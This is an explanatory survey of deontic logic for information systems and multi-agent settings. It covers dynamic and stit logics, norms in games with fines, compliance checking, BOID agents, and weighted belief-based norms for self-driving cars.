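Preferring sunshine to rain does not imply that anybody ought to make the sun shine. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum consider it important to separate what ought to be from what somebody ought to do, as a way of overcoming the paradoxes. For example, "there ought to be no dog" is about a state of affairs, and "remove the dog" is about an action.

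Meyer's dynamic deontic logic, from 1988, gives each action a name and uses a constant V for "a violation has occurred". An action α is forbidden if V holds after every way of performing it, which is written $[\alpha]V$. It is permitted if at least one way of performing it does not lead to V, and obligatory if not performing it leads to V. Dynamic logic was developed for reasoning about computer programs, so it can join actions into sequences. For example, one can write that drinking and then driving leads to a violation, although neither does by itself. This suits contracts and procedures, where the steps are known in advance.

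The formula doesn't specify who acts, unless we include the person in the name of the action. It also can't express that there is something Anna could do to avoid a violation, only that certain named actions would avoid it. If an action α is impossible, $[\alpha]V$ is true because there is no way of performing α, so every impossible action is forbidden. Deadlines also require extending the logic. Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, added temporal logic so that an agent could keep an agenda of things to do by a certain time or as soon as possible.

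### Actions identified by agent and result

Stit logic is built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". It identifies an action by who performs it and what it ensures, not by a name. Its models are trees in which each branch is a possible history of the world. At any moment, each action available to an agent corresponds to a set of histories, because chance and other people also influence what happens. The agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history that the chosen action allows.

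John Horty, who developed deontic stit logic, gives each history a value. Roughly, something ought to be the case if it holds in the best histories. Horty's gambling case shows that "the agent ought to see to it that A" cannot be defined as "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that A". An agent has 5 dollars. She can keep them, or gamble them and end up with either 10 dollars or nothing. In the best history she gambles and ends up with 10 dollars, so it ought to be that she gambles. But it does not follow that she ought to gamble, since the same action could also leave her with nothing.

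The agent can choose an action but not a history, so Horty ranks actions. One action is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as every possible outcome of the other, and the reverse is not true. Gambling her money can give 10 or 0, and refraining leaves her with 5. Neither action is better, so neither is one she ought to take. If the worst result of gambling were 5 instead of 0, gambling would be better, and she ought to gamble.

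This ranking does not depend on probabilities. If she had a 90 percent chance of winning, gambling would be worth 9 dollars on average, but Horty's logic would still not imply that she ought to gamble or that she ought to refrain. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention that one could represent probabilities explicitly, which would require a semantics based on decision theory.

Time also complicates the ranking. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Horty assigns 10 to accepting and writing the review, 0 to accepting and not writing it, 5 to declining, and 4 to declining but writing it anyway. If we evaluate whole plans, the best plan is to accept and then write, so he ought to accept. If we evaluate only today's choice, accepting leads to 10 or 0 and declining to 5 or 4,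 so neither is better, just as in the gambling case. But many people think he ought to decline because he won't write the review. Neither calculation gives this result, because neither uses that prediction. The same question came up with Chisholm's man, whether to treat one's own future failure as a fact.

Stit logic can express abilities, including what a group can achieve together, which is hard to do in dynamic logic. But stit logic cannot distinguish two actions that have the same result. If a lease requires the tenant to give notice by registered letter, the result "the landlord has been notified" doesn't specify how notice was given, so we have to add a proposition about the letter.

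### One logic with time, agents and duties

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine stit operators with "next", "until" and a separate ought for each agent. Time proceeds in steps, and at each step the model marks at least one of each agent's possible actions as allowed. An agent ought to see to it that A if A holds whichever allowed action the agent performs. The model does not rank outcomes, so in the gambling case its builder has to decide which actions are allowed. An agent's duties at a step do not depend on what anyone does at that step.

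With these operators, Rong and Ding can describe changes in duties. If someone offers to sell you a phone, you have what the jurist Wesley Hohfeld called a power. You can do something now after which you ought to pay and the seller ought to hand over the phone. Rong and Ding write this as

$$\Diamond[a]X(O_a[a]p_1 \wedge O_b[b]p_2)$$

where $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that", $[a]$ "the buyer sees to it that", and X "at the next step". The formulas $p_1$ and $p_2$ stand for the payment and the handover, and b is the seller. The formula does not have to name the action, as it would in dynamic logic. They acknowledge a weakness, which is that $\Diamond$ stands for physical possibility. A buyer who is locked in a cellar without a phone may have the legal power to accept the offer but no way of doing so.

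Another of their examples is a loan with no fixed repayment date, where the borrower must pay interest every year until repaying the principal. Their "until" is true only if the repayment eventually happens. The formula is therefore false for a borrower who never repays, even though that borrower should keep paying interest. One can fix this within their language by defining a weaker "until" that doesn't require repayment.

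Their main result is a set of axioms and rules that prove exactly the formulas true in all such models. They also show that the logic is decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any formula is satisfiable. The memory their method needs may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though they call this a very rough upper bound.

Rong and Ding do not explain why certain actions are allowed, or how norms persist or end. In their logic, someone would have to specify by hand whether Anna's obligation to pay 100 continues after day 30. An earlier logic by Broersen and Julien Brunel has principles for carrying obligations forward in time, but only for a single agent. Rong and Ding suggest that a logic for several agents should represent rights as tokens, which agents keep by default and can transfer to each other.

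## Games, compliance and what agents believe and want

Rong and Ding's models mark some actions as allowed, but nothing in them makes an agent choose an allowed action. The tutorial's last three questions are about agents who can break a norm and may gain by doing so.

### Changing a game with a fine

As an illustration, suppose two fishing firms share a lake. Each can keep to a quota (cooperate) or overfish (defect). The payoffs, with firm A's first, are:

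| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

Now add a norm that requires cooperation, with a fine for defecting. Defecting gains a firm 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected fine has to exceed 2. If inspectors detect a share p of violations, the fine f must satisfy

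$$p \cdot f > 2$$

The fine must exceed 4 if half of violations are detected, and 20 if a tenth are detected. This assumes that the firms care only about their average payoff and can afford the fine.

A fine that is slightly too low still changes the firms' incentives. With an expected fine of 1.5, a firm does better by defecting if the other cooperates (3.5 instead of 3), but by cooperating if the other defects (0 instead of −0.5). One firm may therefore keep to the quota while the other overfishes, pays the occasional fine and makes a profit.

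In their 2013 survey, Broersen and colleagues distinguish norms that oppose individual preferences from norms that agree with them, as in coordination problems. Not every norm therefore needs a fine. For example, if everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left.

### Norms that agents follow without fines

In *Normative System Games* (2007), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge study when agents would choose to comply even though nobody punishes them. They represent a system as a set of states connected by arrows, where each arrow is a possible step and belongs to the agent who takes it. A normative system is a set of forbidden arrows that leaves at least one legal arrow out of every state. Before entering the system, each agent chooses to respect either all the restrictions on its own steps or none of them.

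In their example, two agents want a resource that they can't share. At each step, whoever has it can keep it or hand it over. Each agent has a list of eight goals above a trivial one, from "I might have the resource at some point" to "I always have it", and its utility is the number of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Without norms, both agents are at level 4, where it always remains possible to get the resource later. If a norm obliges whoever has the resource to hand it over at the next step, both rise to level 6, where each is sure to keep getting it back. But if only one agent complies, it stays at 4 and the other rises to 7. The gains compared with having no norm are:

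| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents gain if both comply, but each gains more by defecting while the other complies. Ågotnes and colleagues call a normative system a Nash implementation if no agent would gain by being the only one to defect. The norm about handing over is therefore not a Nash implementation.

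Bad norms can be Nash implementations. By the paper's figures, a norm that forbids only agent 1 to hand over the resource is one, because agent 1 rises to level 5 by complying and agent 2 has nothing to comply with. Agent 2, however, falls to 0. If the norm forbids both agents to hand over the resource, both fall to 0, since neither can be sure of ever having it. This norm is also stable, because neither agent can improve its own position by giving the resource away. A designer therefore has to check who benefits from a norm as well as whether it is stable.

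Checking whether a given normative system is a Nash implementation takes polynomial time. Finding out whether a system has any Nash implementation is NP-complete, even with two agents, so the search may be long. The levels are only ranks, so a designer can't subtract a fine from them as in the fishing example. Ågotnes and colleagues note that using comparable numbers instead wouldn't affect their results.

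### Which behaviour to require

In *A Deontic Logic for Socially Optimal Norms*, Broersen, Mastop and colleagues (2008) use agents' preferences to derive which norms a legislator should introduce. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma about lying. Two players get 3 each if both tell the truth and 1 each if both lie. If only one lies, the liar gets 4 and the other gets 0. All the norms rest on a general one, that no group may act in a way that disregards the interests of society as a whole. They measure those interests by Pareto efficiency. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

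They conclude that the two players together have an obligation to reach the outcome where both tell the truth, but that neither has an individual obligation not to lie, because neither can secure that outcome alone. This makes it hard for a legislator to decide whom to fine. In a paper that Boella, Verhagen and van der Torre (2007) summarize in *07122 Abstracts Collection*, Christophe Garion and Laurence Cholvy argue that the individual obligations that follow from a group's obligation depend on what its members are able to do and what they are determined to do.

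Pareto efficiency also does not rule out the case where only one player lies, because moving to mutual honesty would lower the liar's payoff by 1. Broersen and colleagues point this out, but they still want the legislator to treat that case as a violation. This requires a further criterion, such as the total payoff, which is 6 if both players are honest and 4 if only one lies. They leave the question of whether a norm chosen this way would change anyone's behaviour to later work.

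### Violation games

Van der Torre's 2010 paper "Violation games" makes games the foundation of deontic logic. In Meyer's dynamic logic, an action is obligatory if failing to do it leads to a violation in every case. In a violation game it is enough that the agent expects this:

$$Ox = E(\neg x \to V)$$

Pigozzi and van der Torre retell the paper's example of a boy who has to eat his vegetables. At first he eats them because his mother tells him to. Later he refuses, so his parents give him dessert only if he eats them. Then he starts to negotiate, and sometimes gets dessert anyway because he has eaten some of the vegetables, it is his birthday, or his parents don't feel like arguing. He still has an obligation as long as he expects to lose his dessert most times he refuses. When his parents usually give in, the norm is no longer in force.

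On this account a norm can end without anyone repealing it, which the logics of norm change do not cover. But "most of the time" is the wrong test for the fishing firms. If inspectors catch a tenth of violations and the fine is 25, both firms will keep to the quota, even though a firm that broke it would usually go unpunished. A test based on the expected cost of a violation would avoid this problem. Pigozzi and van der Torre do say they merge recognizing a violation and punishing it only to keep the example simple.

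They also describe norm creation games, in which agents work out what the norm is. If a child is drowning and there is one bystander, that person will probably jump in, but with a hundred bystanders perhaps nobody will. Van der Torre suggests that each bystander should ask which norm she would accept if the child were her own, and then follow it. If the only norm she can ask for is that everybody jumps, a hundred people end up in the water. If the bystanders can tell who swims well, they can settle on a norm that requires only good swimmers to jump.

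Pigozzi and van der Torre's 2017 list of open challenges still included basing a deontic logic both on games and on deriving obligations from explicit norms.

### Preventing, punishing and checking in advance

Boella and colleagues, in their 2009 guidelines, call norms a kind of soft constraint, but a designer can sometimes turn one into a hard constraint. If the library allows five loans, its software can refuse a sixth. The designer has to translate the norm into steps that the system controls, like the forbidden arrows above, and make sure users always have a legal next step. The program then doesn't need to record violations or include contrary-to-duty norms, which would never apply. But the library can't force Anna to bring a book back, because she controls that step. Making violations impossible can also do harm, for example if a medicine cabinet stays locked in an emergency that its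 designer didn't foresee.

Where violations remain possible, a program has to detect them and respond, so the representation of each norm has to include who must act, by when, what counts as evidence and what happens after a violation. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti describe such a system in the 2007 collection by Boella and colleagues. Certain events activate norms, which create commitments for agents in particular roles. Each norm also specifies the sanctions for violating it. Fornara and Colombetti argue that enforcement makes an open system predictable enough that taking part is rational. The norms also have to depend on conditions that the program can observe. A program can register that a library book came back on Friday, but a librarian has to check whether it is in good condition.

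A third task is to check a process against the rules before anyone uses it. For example, a program checking a company's procedure for paying its bills examines every way the procedure could run and looks for one that breaks a norm. The norms and the procedure must therefore be described in the same vocabulary, and the procedure's description must include exceptional branches, such as what happens when a manager is ill. Marco Alberti and colleagues, in the same collection, use a single contract language, SCIFF, for both monitoring and advance checks. One proof procedure verifies whether the parties are fulfilling a contract, and a variant verifies properties of the contract itself.

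Someone also has to decide whether a violation with a remedy counts as compliance. If the company's procedure always pays Anna's kind of bill late and adds the 5, it always meets the later obligation but never the original one. To report this correctly, the checker has to distinguish the original obligation from the remedy. Staff may not follow even a faultless procedure, so a company may also need monitoring.

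### When others may not comply

In the example of John's debt to Peter, unrestricted deontic detachment implies that Peter is obliged to write a receipt even though John has not yet paid. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore look for a method in which agents assume that they themselves will comply, but not that others will.

They first record which agent controls each proposition, and require each norm to be addressed to one agent. Then they derive obligations for each agent separately. Let F be the facts and $N^a$ the norms addressed to agent a, leaving out those whose demands the facts already rule out. The derivation starts with no obligations and repeats one step:

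$$E^a_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E^a_{n+1} = \{\psi \mid (\varphi, \psi) \in N^a,\ F \cup E^a_n \models \varphi\}$$

A norm applies if its condition follows from the facts together with what the same agent already ought to do. If a step would contradict the facts, the set stays unchanged. John ought to pay because his debt is a fact. Peter has no obligation yet, because John's payment is neither a fact nor one of Peter's own duties. An author who controls both font sizes still has both obligations under the publisher's instructions.

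Blocking every chain of norms that mentions another agent would be simpler, but it would block too much. Suppose that John has paid, and that Peter must file a copy if John has paid and Peter has written a receipt. This condition mentions John, but his payment is already a fact, and writing the receipt is Peter's own duty. The method therefore correctly concludes that Peter ought to write the receipt and file the copy.

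The method does not represent time, and Pigozzi and van der Torre leave its logical analysis for later. It also assumes that agents will do what they themselves ought to do, which fails for Professor Procrastinate. Pigozzi and van der Torre compare the problem with game theory, where agents assume that others will act in their own interest. In the fishing example, a firm that knows the fine is too low has good reason not to expect the other firm to comply.

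### Agents with different priorities

The BOID architecture, which Broersen, van der Torre and others developed from about 2001, is a design for agents whose beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can conflict. Each of the four is a component with its own conditional rules, which the agent applies to what it observes. When two rules give incompatible results, the agent follows the rule from the component with the higher priority. This produces a set of goals, and the agent then plans how to achieve them. Beliefs usually have the highest priority, since otherwise the agent would engage in wishful thinking. The order of the other three determines what type of agent it is.

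Suppose it is day 29 and Anna has exactly 100 left. Her bill of 100 is due tomorrow, but she wants to spend the money on a concert ticket, and she believes she can't do both. If she is benevolent, her obligations take priority over her desires, so her goal is to pay the bill. If she is egocentric, her desires take priority, so she buys the ticket. Broersen and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the main issue is norm acceptance, since benevolent agents are more willing to internalize norms.

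A benevolent agent also needs a policy for intentions, such as the one Anna has if she decided last week to buy the ticket. In the 2007 collection, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo examine "social agents", whose obligations prevail over their intentions. They find that this type of agent either requires more complex computations or has philosophical drawbacks.

A strict order of priority can't represent trade-offs. An egocentric Anna will ignore a surcharge of any size unless she desires to avoid it. A benevolent Anna will keep a trivial rule even if that means giving up something she cares about very much. She will also obey a bad rule as readily as a good one. Broersen was still working on the architecture in 2020, when the programme of the University of Luxembourg's *Deontic Logic in 2020-2030* (2020) listed his talk "How to make the BOID ethical".

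### What an agent knows

Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan published "The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation" in 2006. In their main example, a doctor's neighbour is ill, but the doctor doesn't know it. Intuitively, she has no obligation to treat him until his daughter tells her he is ill. The daughter's news changes what the doctor knows, but not the illness or the norms. On their account, roughly, an agent is obliged to do something if she knows that doing it is part of every best way for events to continue.

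In input/output logic, the norm would be the pair (neighbour ill, treat him), and whether the doctor violates it depends on what we count as a fact. She violates it while she sits at home, unaware of the illness, if the facts are whatever is true, but not if they are only what she knows. The second reading suits a program that advises her, since the program can use only the information it has. But under that reading, people can avoid violating a norm by not finding out the facts. A hospital can't excuse itself by saying that nobody noticed a patient's heart attack, because it has a duty to monitor its patients.

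Knowledge also matters for judging an act afterwards. Broersen combined stit logic with a logic of knowledge to distinguish ways of acting that criminal law treats differently, such as acting knowingly and acting intentionally. An agent knowingly sees to it that A if she sees to it that A in every situation she can't tell apart from the actual one. Suppose a pharmacist mislabels a bottle and a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug from it. The nurse sees to it that the patient gets the wrong drug, but not knowingly, because for all she knows the bottle contains the right one. A norm against knowingly giving the wrong drug is therefore weaker than a norm against giving it.

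### Choosing the least serious violation

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, October 2026) combines several of these ideas. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) In this logic, the condition of a norm can refer to an agent's beliefs. The logic distinguishes "don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist there" from "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". If a self-driving car is unsure whether a cyclist is there, only the second norm applies.

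Obligations in this logic can only concern simple propositions, not combinations with "and" or "or". This restriction blocks Ross's paradox and, without the belief operators, reduces reasoning to ordinary propositional logic. An action can be both obligatory and forbidden without every statement following from that conflict.

Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. In their example, a car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, but not whether there is a cyclist on its right. The norm to move right for emergency vehicles has weight 1, and the norm not to move right when there is a cyclist has weight 2. The costs are:

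| Decision | Cost if there is a cyclist | Cost if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

The car assumes the worst case that its beliefs allow, so it doesn't move. If there is no cyclist, moving would have been better, so the subjective and objective optima differ. The worst-case rule also ignores how likely a cyclist is. Judged by average outcome, the car should move whenever the probability of a cyclist is below one half. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averages because the situations compatible with the car's beliefs need not be equally likely.

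They prove that the two optima coincide if the agent's beliefs are correct, though possibly incomplete, and the norms depend only on what its beliefs or its decision settle. In the example, they rewrite the norms as "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". Under these norms, a car that stays put because it is unsure about the cyclist violates nothing on either view. But it behaves as it did before, and the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind it. The new norms remove the disagreement by changing what counts as a violation. They also give the car no reason to check for a cyclist. The logic cannot express an obligation to have a certain belief, so a designer would have to add an action of checking the right-hand side and make it obligatory.

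When norms depend only on such matters, a program can quickly translate the decision into weighted MaxSAT, the standard problem of satisfying a set of required clauses while minimizing the total weight of any other clauses broken. Each norm becomes one breakable clause. The weights also handle contrary-to-duty norms, because having a dog without a sign always carries a greater penalty than having a dog with one. They allow trade-offs that a strict order of priority rules out, but several minor violations can then outweigh a serious one, so the designer has to choose the weights carefully. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement the translation and test how well it scales. They also leave for later cases where several agents decide at once, such as two cars that each have to predict whether the other will pull over.
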